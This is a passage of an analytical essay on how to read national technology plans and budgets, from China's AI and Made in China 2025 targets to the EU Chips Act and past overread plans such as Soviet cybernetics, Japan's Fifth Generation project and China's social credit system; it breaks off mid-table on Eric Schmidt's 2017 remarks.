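India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 10,372 crore rupees over five years, about 1.25 billion dollars (a crore is 10 million). An even split would give more than 2,000 crore a year, but the government budgeted 552 crore for the financial year 2024–25. It later cut its estimate of that year's spending to 173 crore, less than a third of the budget, even though the mission had full legal approval. New programmes often start slowly because officials must first hire staff and run tenders, so a weak first year is poor evidence that a government has lost interest, though several weak years in a row would be much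 stronger evidence.

The US Congress funds programmes in two steps. An authorisation sets up a programme and states how much it may receive, while an appropriation allows an agency to spend. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated 52.7 billion dollars for semiconductors. It also authorised large increases for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic AI research, but left later Congresses to appropriate the money. For 2024 the act authorised about 15.6 billion dollars for the foundation, but Congress appropriated about 9.1 billion. Anyone who added up every number in the act would therefore overestimate American spending, much as American commentators overestimated Tianjin's.

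### What budgets leave out

Applying the five questions usually reduces a headline sum, but governments also support AI in ways that never appear as AI spending. Procurement is the easiest of these to check. Beraja and colleagues put Chinese government purchases of AI at 5.6 billion dollars a year, which is comparable to CSET's whole estimate for research. A contract notice normally names a buyer, a supplier, a product and a price, so it shows that an office wanted a system enough to pay for it. The Changping police software was a purchase of this kind. Luong cites a 2020 contract in which China's military hired the AI company 4Paradigm to supply decision-making software. That contract is firmer evidence of military interest than any passage in a plan.

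Procurement records have gaps because military buyers do not publish everything, and one large contract may bundle AI with cameras and cabling. DiPippo and colleagues find that overall Chinese government procurement has fallen along with public revenue, so a drop in AI contracts could reflect a shortage of money instead of a change in priorities.

Tax relief does not appear in a spending budget because the government never collects the money. DiPippo and colleagues found that tax breaks for listed Chinese companies peaked in 2022, but that tax incentives have become more important to companies' research spending. Electricity discounts can also lower companies' costs without raising an AI budget. In 2025 Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered discounts of up to 50% on power to large data centres that used Chinese chips.

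Readers can overestimate or underestimate the public support in loans. Triolo writes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that bank loans to small and medium-sized technology firms reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. Firms have to repay that money, so the public support is only the interest they save. A firm that borrows 1 billion yuan at 3 percentage points below the market rate saves 30 million yuan a year. Even so, the total savings can be large. DiPippo and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that cheap borrowing was worth more than 2 per cent of Chinese firms' revenue in 2023, more than in any other region the OECD surveyed.

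Caixin's commentary *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (2026) describes local governments using subsidies and special bonds to build computing centres in the hope of replacing lost property income. The bonds are real public borrowing, but they appear as infrastructure debt rather than AI research.

The government can also make companies pay, so its commitment to a target can be stronger even when the public budget is smaller. DiPippo and colleagues describe a shift since about 2022 from direct spending towards mandates, as local budgets have tightened. Under guidance that Reuters reported in 2025, new data centres with any state funding must use only Chinese-made AI chips. If those chips cost more or perform worse, the data centres' owners bear much of the cost.

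Secret programmes are the hardest to assess. Three of China's original 16 science megaprojects are military, and no public information about them is available. A large undisclosed total still sets an upper limit on secret spending. In 2018 the finance ministry left 309 billion yuan (about 45 billion dollars) unexplained, and the money had to cover every secret science programme China ran from that budget, including AI.

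## How often are targets met, and what does meeting one show?

The industry-size targets in China's 2017 AI plan are the easiest to check, because the country's industry ministry has announced a figure to compare them with. The State Council aimed for a core AI industry of 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said that the core AI industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). By the official count, the industry reached three times its 2025 target and passed its 2030 target five years early.

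Caixin Global's *China's AI Industry Tops $172 Billion as Manufacturing Integration Accelerates* (2026) reported that the ministry released the figure in January as an estimate. In August the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, repeated it and still called it an estimate. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reported that the industry grew 40 per cent in a year.

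### Testing the yardstick

Estimates of the AI industry's size differed widely when the plan came out. Xinhua (2018) reported from a robotics conference that the industry's output had exceeded 70 billion yuan in 2017. China Banking News cited official data that put the AI market that year at 21.69 billion. "Output" and "market" may cover different things, but the choice between them changes how hard the targets look.

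| Size in 2017 | Yearly growth needed to reach 150 billion yuan in 2020 | Yearly growth implied by 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 21.69 billion yuan | 91% | 65% |
| 70 billion yuan | 29% | 43% |

To meet the 2020 target, the industry had to nearly double every year if the lower figure is right, but grow only 29 per cent a year if the higher one is. A document released at the conference already forecast 160 billion yuan for 2020. In that case, the State Council's target was slightly below the market forecast.

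The recent figures also disagree with each other. In *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025), the Beijing city government reported that its core AI industries were worth nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, half the national total. That implies a national total of about 700 billion yuan. But if the national industry grew by 40 per cent to reach 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, it was worth about 860 billion in 2024, and Beijing's share was 41 per cent. If Beijing's figures and the growth rate are both right, the 2025 total was about 980 billion yuan, just short of the 2030 target.

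Shanghai's figures make the totals harder to reconcile. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the city's AI industry above 550 billion yuan in 2025, after growth of more than 30 per cent, which implies about 420 billion in 2024. Beijing and Shanghai together would then have had about 770 billion yuan that year, more than the national total implied by Beijing's figures. Even with a national total of 860 billion, the two cities would have left only 90 billion for the rest of the country, including Guangdong. Shanghai's officials were probably counting a wider category, since their announcement refers to the AI industry, not the core AI industry.

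In CAICT's breakdown, applications made up 55 per cent of the 1.2 trillion yuan (about 660 billion), infrastructure 38 per cent (about 456 billion), and models and the software frameworks for building them 7 per cent (about 84 billion). The growth rates CAICT gives for the three parts (22, 59 and 189 per cent) combine to give 40 per cent overall, so its figures are at least consistent with one another. About half of the year's growth came from infrastructure.

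A total like this can also count the same money more than once. Suppose a chip company sells 10 million yuan of chips to a data centre, the data centre sells 15 million yuan of computing to a software firm, and the software firm sells a product for 30 million. The three firms' sales add up to 55 million yuan, but the final customers paid 30 million. Readers can't tell from the public announcements whether officials add up sales this way. CAICT has led the drafting of two industry standards, one to define the AI sector and one to identify AI companies, so officials were still working on a common definition nine years after the State Council set the targets.

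Even so, the industry almost certainly met the 2025 target. It would have missed only if more than two thirds of the official total did not belong in it, which would mean excluding all the applications and a good part of the infrastructure. The claim that it has already met the 2030 target is much weaker, because removing just over a sixth of the total would put the industry below 1 trillion yuan. But that deadline is still four years away, and even if the true figure for 2025 was only 600 billion yuan, growth of 11 per cent a year would be enough to reach 1 trillion by 2030.

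The State Council also set targets for related industries, including more than 5 trillion yuan by 2025. Xinhua's report of Li's announcement includes no figure for these industries. Any figure would be hard to agree on, because almost any company that uses AI could count as related.

### Goals without a number

The State Council also wanted "some technologies and applications" to be world-leading by 2025. In the opening part of the same plan, as DigiChina translates it, the State Council described China as already leading the world in voice and visual recognition. A goal worded this vaguely can already be met when it is published.

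In 2026 Li cited a newer example, China's first place in the world for downloads of open-source AI models. The lead is real, but downloads measure how many developers want a model, and a free model that is good enough can attract more of them than a better one that costs money. Someone who cared most about scientific results, chips or company profits would choose a different measure and might get a different answer.

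The same applies to the 2030 goal of reaching a world-leading level overall, since judging it requires weighing a lead in one field against a lag in another. A reader who wants to use the goal as a test should choose the measures now, because in 2030 admirers and critics could both easily find a ranking that supports their view.

### Made in China 2025 and the 70 per cent figures

Made in China 2025 is an older and more contested example. The State Council published it in May 2015 as a ten-year plan to move the country from cheap to advanced manufacturing. It covered ten sectors: information technology, machine tools and robots, aerospace, ships, railways, new energy vehicles, power equipment, agricultural machinery, new materials, and medicines and medical devices. Most of its goals for 2025 were general, such as much better quality and higher labour productivity.

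The State Council's 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, called for China to supply 70 per cent of its core components and basic materials by 2025. This figure became famous abroad, and it was the only target of its kind in the plan. The percentages for particular products came from a separate technical roadmap, which a committee of expert advisers drew up later in 2015. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the roadmap as containing detailed targets for market shares, self-sufficiency and technology.

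In March 2018 the US Trade Representative published a report on its investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. The report used the 70 per cent figures as evidence that Beijing meant to replace foreign suppliers, and concluded that a range of Chinese policies were "unreasonable and discriminatory". The Trump administration then put tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, naming industries in the plan. Chinese officials replied that the figures were not mandatory.

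The reply was accurate but incomplete. In Chinese planning terms, the market shares were anticipatory targets at most, and many had only the authority of the experts who wrote them. The American report therefore made the percentages look more official than they were. But officials and state-owned buyers can act on a target that nobody has ordered them to meet. Foreign companies told Boullenois and colleagues that discrimination against them was already common before 2015, but that in many sectors it grew after that year and became concentrated in high technology. The US Chamber of Commerce commissioned the study and its members supplied many of the interviews, so these accounts come from companies with a commercial interest in the issue. They are still better evidence of how Chinese buyers behaved than the percentages are.

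After the tariffs, the Chinese government stopped using the name "Made in China 2025", but the policy continued. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, note that the industry ministry issued guidelines in 2017 for its "Industrial Transformation and Upgrading (Made in China 2025) Fund", and that the 2018 guidelines for the same fund left out the words in brackets. Support for companies also kept growing, with tax benefits for innovation rising by an average of 28.8 per cent a year from 2018 to 2022, according to Boullenois and colleagues.

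### What happened in the ten sectors

Boullenois and colleagues looked at four results separately instead of giving the plan a single pass or fail, and found progress and gaps in each.

| Result | Strongest progress | Remaining gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Less reliance on imports | Memory chips, some medical devices | Specialised products whose foreign makers keep their best technology abroad |
| Less reliance on foreign firms | New energy vehicles, power equipment, industrial cloud services | Biomedicine, high-end machine tools, commercial aircraft, cutting-edge chips |
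| Competitiveness abroad | Telecoms equipment, electric vehicles, ships, drones, high-speed rail | Global revenue and market share in most of the ten sectors |
| Technological leadership | Patents in electric vehicles, new materials, electronics and robotics | Advanced chips |

Chinese companies gained most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large home market (often with state support), or had no established foreign leader. They did worse where foreign companies had decades of experience that was hard to buy or copy, as in aircraft engines and advanced chipmaking.

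Memory chips show why "self-sufficiency" needs a definition. China reduced its imports partly by pressing foreign firms to manufacture inside the country. Suppose Chinese customers buy 100 billion yuan of chips, of which 80 billion are made in China, including 50 billion made in foreign-owned factories. China would be 80 per cent self-sufficient by location and 30 per cent by ownership, so it would meet a 70 per cent target by the first measure and miss it by the second.

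China's share of world chipmaking capacity rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2020, and was forecast to reach 22 per cent in 2030, according to figures from an industry study reproduced in the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025). These figures count factories by location, regardless of who owns them. Boullenois and colleagues found that Chinese firms still lagged significantly at the cutting edge. Part of the reason is that the United States tightened its export controls and its screening of Chinese investment in response to policies that included Made in China 2025, so by publishing its ambitions Beijing made some of them harder to achieve.

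The plan's goals also changed. MERICS notes that the plan was first meant to keep China from stalling at a middle-income level, and that self-reliance became the priority only later. The record looks mixed in a different way when judged against the original 2015 purpose. Boullenois and colleagues report that the plan helped build large, competitive industries, while productivity growth across the economy stagnated and local governments wasted money on duplicate projects.

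Summaries of the study have become more favorable over time. Its executive summary describes substantial progress but continuing dependence on foreign technology. In a later publication for the same sponsor, *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, Rhodium Group wrote that the outcomes had tracked the original ambitions "to a striking degree". That sentence omits the shortfalls in aircraft, machine tools and advanced chips.

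### Did the plan cause the results?

Chinese manufacturers were growing before 2015 and would have kept growing without the plan, so measuring what it added requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. Branstetter and Li tried to make this estimate for companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges.

The government never published a list of the firms it was supporting. Publicly listed firms described 285,977 subsidies in their accounts, but only 109 of the descriptions named the "Made in China 2025" plan. So Branstetter and Li searched the firms' annual reports from 2015 to 2018 for that phrase. A manual check indicated that firms using it expected to benefit from the plan. After dropping firms with unsuitable data, they had 1,657 manufacturers and treated 718 of them as beneficiaries.

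They then compared how the two groups changed over time, a method that economists call difference-in-differences. If beneficiaries raised their research spending from 4 to 5 per cent of sales while other firms went from 3 to 3.5 per cent, the estimated effect is 0.5 percentage points. The beneficiaries' higher starting point doesn't matter, because the method only compares changes. In simplified form, the equation is

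y = β(P × T) + controls + firm effect + year effect + error

where y is a result such as productivity, T is 1 for a beneficiary and 0 for any other firm, and P is 1 from the year a firm first mentioned the plan. β is the estimated effect of the plan. The firm effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the year effect removes whatever happened to all of them in the same year.

Beneficiaries received about 20 per cent more in innovation subsidies than they otherwise would have, but no more in subsidies overall, so officials may mainly have relabelled or redirected money. Their research spending rose by about 0.45 percentage points of sales, compared with an average of 3.9 per cent for the whole sample. Branstetter and Li found no statistically significant gains in patents, productivity or profit margins. The results held when they extended the data to 2021. The version published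 in 2024 reached the same conclusion, according to SCCEI's *Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*

This does not prove that the plan did nothing. For the broadest measure of productivity, the best estimate was a gain of about 1 per cent, with a margin of error from a loss of about 2 per cent to a gain of nearly 5 per cent. Many useful policies would have effects within that range. Firms that never mentioned the plan may also have benefited from it, which would shrink the measured difference between the two groups. When Branstetter and Li instead classed every firm in the ten sectors as a beneficiary, the difference in innovation subsidies was no longer significant.

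Patents are also hard to attribute to the plan, because beneficiaries' patenting was already rising faster than other firms' before it began, and applicants for one of the ministry's funds had to submit information about their intellectual property. SCCEI notes that the chosen firms were also already larger and spent more on research. Someone who simply compared supported firms with the rest in 2018 would have credited the plan with strengths that had helped the firms get chosen.

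These findings can be consistent with Rhodium's more favourable ones because the two studies measured different things. Boullenois and colleagues measured the progress of whole industries, which includes the work of new companies, unlisted companies such as Huawei, and the effects of every other programme that supported them. Branstetter and Li measured whether listed firms tied to one programme pulled ahead of other listed firms. An industry can catch up with its foreign rivals even if one programme supporting it adds little.

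The AI industry figures are harder still to attribute. The State Council published its targets five years before ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush into AI, and spending then also soared in the United States, which had no national target for the industry's size. We can't observe how China's industry would have grown without the 2017 plan. The plan may well have helped by drawing local officials and investors into the field early, as Sheehan argues, but we can't tell how much from the industry's total of 1.2 trillion yuan.

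### Europe's fifth of the world's chips

In 2021 the European Commission set a target for the EU to produce 20 per cent, by value, of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips by 2030. The Chips Act, which came into force in 2023, was supposed to help reach it. The European Court of Auditors judged in 2025 that the Act was very unlikely to be enough. In July 2024 the Commission had forecast a share of 11.7 per cent in 2030.

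The auditors found that the starting point did not match the target. The Commission had assumed that the EU had a 10 per cent share in 2020 and needed to double it. But that figure was EU-headquartered companies' share of revenue across the whole chip industry. The Commission defined cutting-edge chips as those below 5 nanometres, a measure of how finely a factory can make circuits. In 2020 only two companies were manufacturing at 5 nanometres, in Taiwan and South Korea. No factory in the EU could make anything finer than 22, so the EU's share under the target's wording was zero.

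Whether a country meets a target for its share of the world market also depends on how fast other countries expand. The auditors calculated that the EU would need about four times its production capacity to double its share of a fast-growing market. An earlier strategy, from 2013, failed because other countries expanded faster than Europe. European capacity grew by 63 per cent between 2012 and 2022, which would count as a success for most industrial policies, but Europe's share of the market fell.

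The Commission had little control over the outcome. Of about 86 billion euros in expected investment under the Chips Act, it was responsible for around 4.5 billion, and member states and companies for nearly all the rest. None of the member states the auditors visited had set out a national contribution to the 20 per cent target. Chipmakers and national officials told the auditors they saw the target as an aspiration and did not expect to reach it. A single company's decision could also undo much of the planning. Science|Business reports that Intel, for example, cancelled a 30-billion-euro factory in Magdeburg, in eastern Germany.

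By June 2026 the EU was making only 10.5 per cent of the world's chips, according to Agence Europe's *EU wants to secure its place in global market*. The Chips Act had brought 52 billion euros of investment and 16,000 direct jobs, according to the same report. Pierre Chastanet, a Commission official, argued that the Act had kept Europe's share steady while the world market doubled. His argument is a reasonable defence of the policy, but not of the target. The Commission has since proposed a second act in its *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0* (2026).

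### Three quarters of European firms

The EU's target for business use of AI came from the same set of 2030 goals, known as the Digital Decade. Under the law that EU institutions adopted in 2022, the target is for 75 per cent of firms to use at least one of cloud computing, big data and AI. A firm that rents online storage and has never used AI can therefore count, although people often describe the target as 75 per cent of firms using AI.

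Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of Finnish firms used cloud services in spring 2026. Finland has therefore passed the legal target with cloud services alone, although its AI use, at 55 per cent, is still 20 points below the target. In Latvia, half of firms paid for cloud services and 18.5 per cent used AI, according to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026).

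Under the version of the target that counts only AI, 75 per cent of EU firms would have to use it by 2030, which looked out of reach until recently. The share rose from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 20 per cent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, and would have to rise by 11 percentage points a year to meet the target. National figures for 2026 show adoption speeding up in several countries.

| Country | Firms using AI, 2025 | Firms using AI, 2026 | Increase, percentage points |
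|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 38% | 55% | 17 |
| Germany | 26% | 37% | 11 |
| Latvia | 12.2% | 18.5% | 6.3 |

The German figures, from Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), cover firms with at least 10 employees. AI use among these firms is growing at exactly the pace the EU as a whole would need. But three countries are too few to represent all 27 members, and adoption usually slows as it reaches the last firms. In Latvia, 62.9 per cent of large firms used AI, compared with 15.3 per cent of small ones, and most firms are small.

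The surveys also count any use of at least one AI technology, so a company where one employee writes product descriptions with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs its factory with AI. If the EU reaches 75 per cent, that would show that AI has spread widely, but not that it has changed how European companies work. Much of the credit would also belong to the companies, most of them outside Europe, that made AI cheap and easy to use after 2022.

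### Which targets tend to be met?

Governments seem to do best with targets for an amount, in a field that is already growing, where they can influence who buys. The core AI industry meets these conditions, as do China's home markets for trains and power equipment. Targets for a share of the world market are harder to meet because foreign competitors have targets and subsidies of their own. In all ten sectors of Made in China 2025, newer Chinese firms took market share from established foreign companies in China, but in most of those sectors Chinese firms still trailed abroad. Targets at the technological frontier have the worst record here, in Europe as well as China, because a well-funded program can build a factory much faster than it can develop the knowledge to run an advanced one.

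Loosely defined targets are also easier to meet, which is the least encouraging part of the pattern. The AI industry total and the European adoption target both become easier to meet as their definitions widen, whereas the definition of a 5-nanometre chip is fixed.

The evidence is thin. It covers a few prominent targets from two governments, and foreign researchers studied those targets because they were controversial or easy to look up. The results aren't independent, since the same AI boom raised both China's industry figures and European adoption. Even if they were, a government that met only half its targets would still meet three in a row one time in eight. Schindowski and colleagues describe the systematic study of China's industrial policy as "still in its infancy". Other Chinese targets, such as the regions' growth targets for 2025, have a much worse record.

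Governments also bias the record, because ministers announce the targets they have met and tend to stop mentioning the others. Boullenois and colleagues list several unrealistic Chinese five-year plans from the years after 1978 that officials abandoned halfway through. Few people now check those plans. A fairer test would be to list every numerical target in a plan on the day it comes out, fix a definition and a data source for each, and follow them all to the deadline. The industry ministry's 2018 action plan, with its figures for speech recognition, translation and chips, would be a good place to start.

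## Which foreign plans were overread?

Foreign governments often respond to a plan years before anyone can tell whether it was carried out. Overreading a plan means inferring more commitment from it than the evidence available at the time supports. A wrong forecast does not prove overreading, because a careful reader can be unlucky. In four well-known cases between 1961 and 2017, evidence against the alarming reading was already in print or easy to find.

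### Soviet cybernetics

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed cybernetics in 1948 as a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Soviet newspapers attacked it as pseudo-science in Stalin's last years. After his death, Soviet scientists embraced it and stretched the word to cover almost any use of computers and mathematical models. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes what followed in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009).

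In October 1961 the Soviet Communist Party adopted a new programme promising that cybernetics, computers and control systems would be "widely applied" in industry, transport, planning, statistics and management. That month, scientists at the Academy of Sciences published a much more specific book, *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. One contributor, Anatoly Kitov, wanted to link computer centres across the country into a single system for controlling the economy. Kitov, a colonel, wanted the network to process economic data in peacetime and military data in war, as Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*. The Party had promised wide use of computers, but the network was only a proposal from scientists who needed officials to pay for it.

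CIA analysts treated the Soviet scientists' enthusiasm as government policy. On 15 October 1962 John Ford, who led the agency's task force on Soviet cybernetics, briefed the attorney general, Robert Kennedy, and other senior officials. Two days later Ford sent a written summary to Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy. Schlesinger then warned Robert Kennedy that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole groups of industries run by self-teaching computers. He wrote that "we are finished" if America continued to neglect cybernetics.

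In November the president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' work. Wiesner set up a panel of experts, which met in 1963. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer on the panel, later recalled reporting that the CIA's document was "a fairy story". He added that if the panel had called the Soviet programme dangerous, American AI research would have had all the money it could use.

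The panel stopped meeting after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation, but the CIA kept issuing warnings. It reported in 1964 that architects were drawing up plans for the network's Moscow headquarters, and in 1965 that regional centres would be connected by 1967. The preface to the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) treats the 1961 congress as having decided to make cybernetics an instrument of national policy. CIA analysts had counted more than 100 new Soviet computer centres in a year and thought that some of them might join several thousand others in a nationwide network.

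The Soviet Union never built the planned system. Gerovitch found that the "centres" rarely had more than one machine and were not connected to each other. The Moscow institute that was supposed to develop the system started in 1963 with a few rooms and no computer. When its first machine arrived in 1967, the staff had to install it in a local high school. The institute's first network consisted of that computer and a better one in Leningrad. Officials whose power depended on controlling economic decisions delayed the reform with repeated reviews. The defence ministry was building its own network and refused to share it, because the ministry already received as much money as it asked for and feared that cooperation would end that.

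Americans had good evidence about Soviet computing before the scare began. Eight American specialists inspected it in 1959 and wrote an extensive report, according to RAND's *Soviet Cybernetics Technology*, and one of them, Willis Ware, later joined Wiesner's panel. On 1 November 1962, less than two weeks after Schlesinger's warning, the economist Kenneth Arrow told the White House that Soviet planners were doing no more with mathematical methods than American companies already did, and that nobody had worked out how to use the mass of data the planners were collecting. The Soviet press was also fairly open about the problems. An issue of Holland's *Soviet Cybernetics* (1967), a RAND series of translated articles, describes input and output devices that broke down nearly every day and magnetic tapes recorded on one machine that another could not read. Even the CIA's 1966 report described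 the network's development as "at an early stage".

The scare may have helped American computing. From 1963 the Pentagon's ARPA (now DARPA) spent heavily on AI, and it later built the network that became the internet. Gerovitch suggests that the Soviet threat drew officials' attention to how people and machines could work together. But J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the ARPA office responsible, had published his idea for a network of computers in 1960, before Ford's briefing, so the scare was at most one cause among several.

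### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Engineers used to define generations of computers by their parts, from vacuum tubes to transistors to ever denser chips. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) planned a fifth generation that would differ in how it worked. The machines would reason from stored knowledge, using many processors at once and programs written as logical statements. *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993), published by JIPDEC, the non-profit centre that organised the planning, gives the goal as a prototype with 1,000 processors making between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences (single steps of reasoning) a second. The planners also hoped, much more vaguely, for computers that would act as intelligent assistants.

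MITI had previously run computer projects to help Japanese firms catch up with foreign ones. This time it wanted Japan to contribute original research, and it invited foreign institutes to join. It announced the project in October 1981 and started work in 1982, with a ten-year schedule that it later extended by a year.

The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum advised the planners of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and praised it in a speech at its launch in Tokyo. He then toured American computer science departments to warn about it, according to Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*. In 1983 Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, in which they argued that knowledge would become the main source of national wealth. They reasoned that Japan had to dominate the knowledge industry because it had few natural resources,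 and that the project was its attempt to do so. They warned that without a large project of its own, America might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They inferred Japan's intention from its supposed needs, so almost any large Japanese computer project would have supported their argument.

In response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, thirteen American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), and the Pentagon started its Strategic Computing Initiative. Britain set up the Alvey programme and the European Community set up ESPRIT. Each of these programmes was larger than the Japanese one.

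| Programme | Total | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | $327 million | 11 | $30 million |
| Strategic Computing (US) | $1 billion | 10 | $100 million |
| Alvey (Britain) | $500 million | 5 | $100 million |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | $1.5 billion | 5 | $300 million |

The Japanese figure is the sum of the yearly budgets that JIPDEC published, about 54 billion yen, converted at the exchange rates JIPDEC used. The other totals come from Garvey, who gives 500 million dollars for Japan. Companies paid about half of the ESPRIT total and part of Alvey's, but even half of ESPRIT's yearly total was five times the Japanese average. MITI's budget for the Japanese project was only 1.9 million dollars in the first year.

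There were other reasons for these programmes besides the threat from Japan. The Pentagon wanted tanks that could drive themselves, and the European Commission had approved a pilot phase of ESPRIT before Strategic Computing existed. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, David Warren, a British specialist in logic programming, describes the perceived Japanese threat as a stimulus for Alvey and MCC. He adds that some other research institutes, in Sweden and elsewhere in Europe, copied the Japanese project because they liked its scientific ideas.

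By 1992 engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project had built five models of parallel computer, one with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Japan's computer industry did not want them, because the market had moved elsewhere. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that MITI was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners, and that the project had trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands (reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged that the public had mistaken a long-term vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. Bibel wrote that the project was so far a "total failure" by an economist's test, but that this was the wrong test for basic research.

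The American scientist John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, visited the project's institute and accurately forecast all this in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), published the same year as their book. He counted about 40 researchers there, all under 35 and on loan from companies for three years. He called the parallel machines a "straightforward engineering task" that would probably succeed, but thought the more ambitious goals needed discoveries that nobody could schedule. One of those goals was giving computers common sense, and when McCarthy asked who was working on it, he learned that no one was. He also objected to "apocalyptic language" that made it sound as though only one country's computer industry could survive.

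American AI researchers had lost much of their funding in the 1970s after promising too much. Garvey argues that the alarm about Japanese success was mistaken and that Feigenbaum used it to win the funding back. Garvey also objects that American computer scientists later called the Japanese project a failure, while nobody judged MCC, Strategic Computing, Alvey or ESPRIT as strictly. One person at a Strategic Computing conference thought the programme had already succeeded because "We've got the money". Feigenbaum may still have believed the warning, since expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) were his field and he expected a great deal from them.

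Even if Garvey's history is right, the response may have done good. Governments were probably spending too little on computing research, and a false alarm can lead them to a sensible budget. McCarthy thought the alarm exaggerated but welcomed MCC because it brought private money into basic research. But the reason for a programme also affects what it funds. Money spent to beat a Japanese project on knowledge processing went partly to expert systems, which disappointed many buyers by the late 1980s. McCarthy had already complained that hopes of quick applications were drawing students away from basic research. After the disappointment, funding for AI fell again, so the alarm may have brought researchers a few well-funded years and then several poorly funded ones.

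### China's social credit plan

In June 2014 China's State Council published an outline for building a "social credit system" by 2020. The Chinese word for credit, 信用 (*xinyong*), covers both a borrower's ability to repay and a person's trustworthiness. The outline used it in both senses and called for more trustworthy conduct from government, business, society and the courts. Its targets for 2020 were basic laws and standards, credit records covering all of society, and effective rewards and punishments. It did not propose a single score for each citizen or a system run by AI.

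Many foreign reporters described China's social credit plan as a single national score for each citizen. The BBC reported in October 2015 that by 2020 a national database would reduce each citizen's record to one number. Reporters had combined the State Council's outline with city experiments and Sesame Credit, a voluntary scoring scheme that the payments company Ant Financial launched in 2015, partly to reward customers. In one of the city experiments, in Rongcheng on the east coast, each adult resident started with 1,000 points, and officials added or deducted points for conduct such as volunteering or traffic offences. Later accounts added facial recognition and AI. Mike Pence, then the American vice-president, described social credit in October 2018 as "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life".

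The most lasting response was the ban on social scoring in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the ban for public authorities in 2021, and the final version, which has applied since February 2025, also covers private companies. The ban does not name China, but China was the example that came up most often in public debate about it. European lawmakers could reasonably want such a rule even if no country had a national score, so the misreading did little harm here.

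China had no national social credit score for citizens in 2020, and it still has none. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who runs the website China Law Translate, spent several years tracing the claim that it did back through news stories to the sources that reporters had merged. Vincent Brussee, then at MERICS, found a fragmented system that mostly dealt with companies and often relied on manual work. Many "social credit" measures were ordinary regulation under a new name, such as lists of firms that had broken food safety rules. Beijing also limited local experiments. In July 2019 the planning agency said cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them, and in December 2020 the State Council told officials that they needed a legal basis for blacklists and penalties.

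Part of the system was coercive, and people could suffer badly under it without having a score. Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has kept a public list of people who have not complied with court judgments, most of them debtors. People on the list can lose the right to fly, take high-speed trains or send their children to expensive private schools, and some courts have displayed their names and faces in public. By the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.5 million attempts to buy train tickets, according to the state's credit information centre. The journalist Liu Hu discovered in 2017 that he could not book a flight because of a dispute over a defamation judgment.

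China also uses data outside the social credit system to control people. Human Rights Watch has documented a police platform in Xinjiang that combines personal records with data from checkpoints and phones to pick out people for investigation, many of them Uyghurs and other Muslims. The police there have far more power over individuals than an official deducting points in Rongcheng. Foreigners who focused on an imaginary score could easily overlook both the platform and the court's list.

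Rogier Creemers had translated the 2014 outline into English before the BBC's report, so a reporter could have checked it and found no score. Stronger evidence came in spring 2017, when a central bank official said that none of the eight companies hoping to run personal credit services, including Ant's, had met the requirements. Daum published a detailed correction that December, ten months before Pence's speech. Chinese officials were partly to blame for the confusion, since one of their slogans promised that anyone who lost trust in one place would face restrictions everywhere.

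### Eric Schmidt and the 2017 AI plan

Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and head of a Pentagon advisory board, spoke about China's new AI plan at a Center for a New American Security conference in Washington on 1 November 2017. He said the Chinese would catch up with the Americans by 2020, be better than them by 2025, and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He then told the audience to stop and consider that the Chinese government had said so itself.

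| | State Council's goal | Schmidt's version | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced world levels | Caught up | American laboratories clearly ahead |
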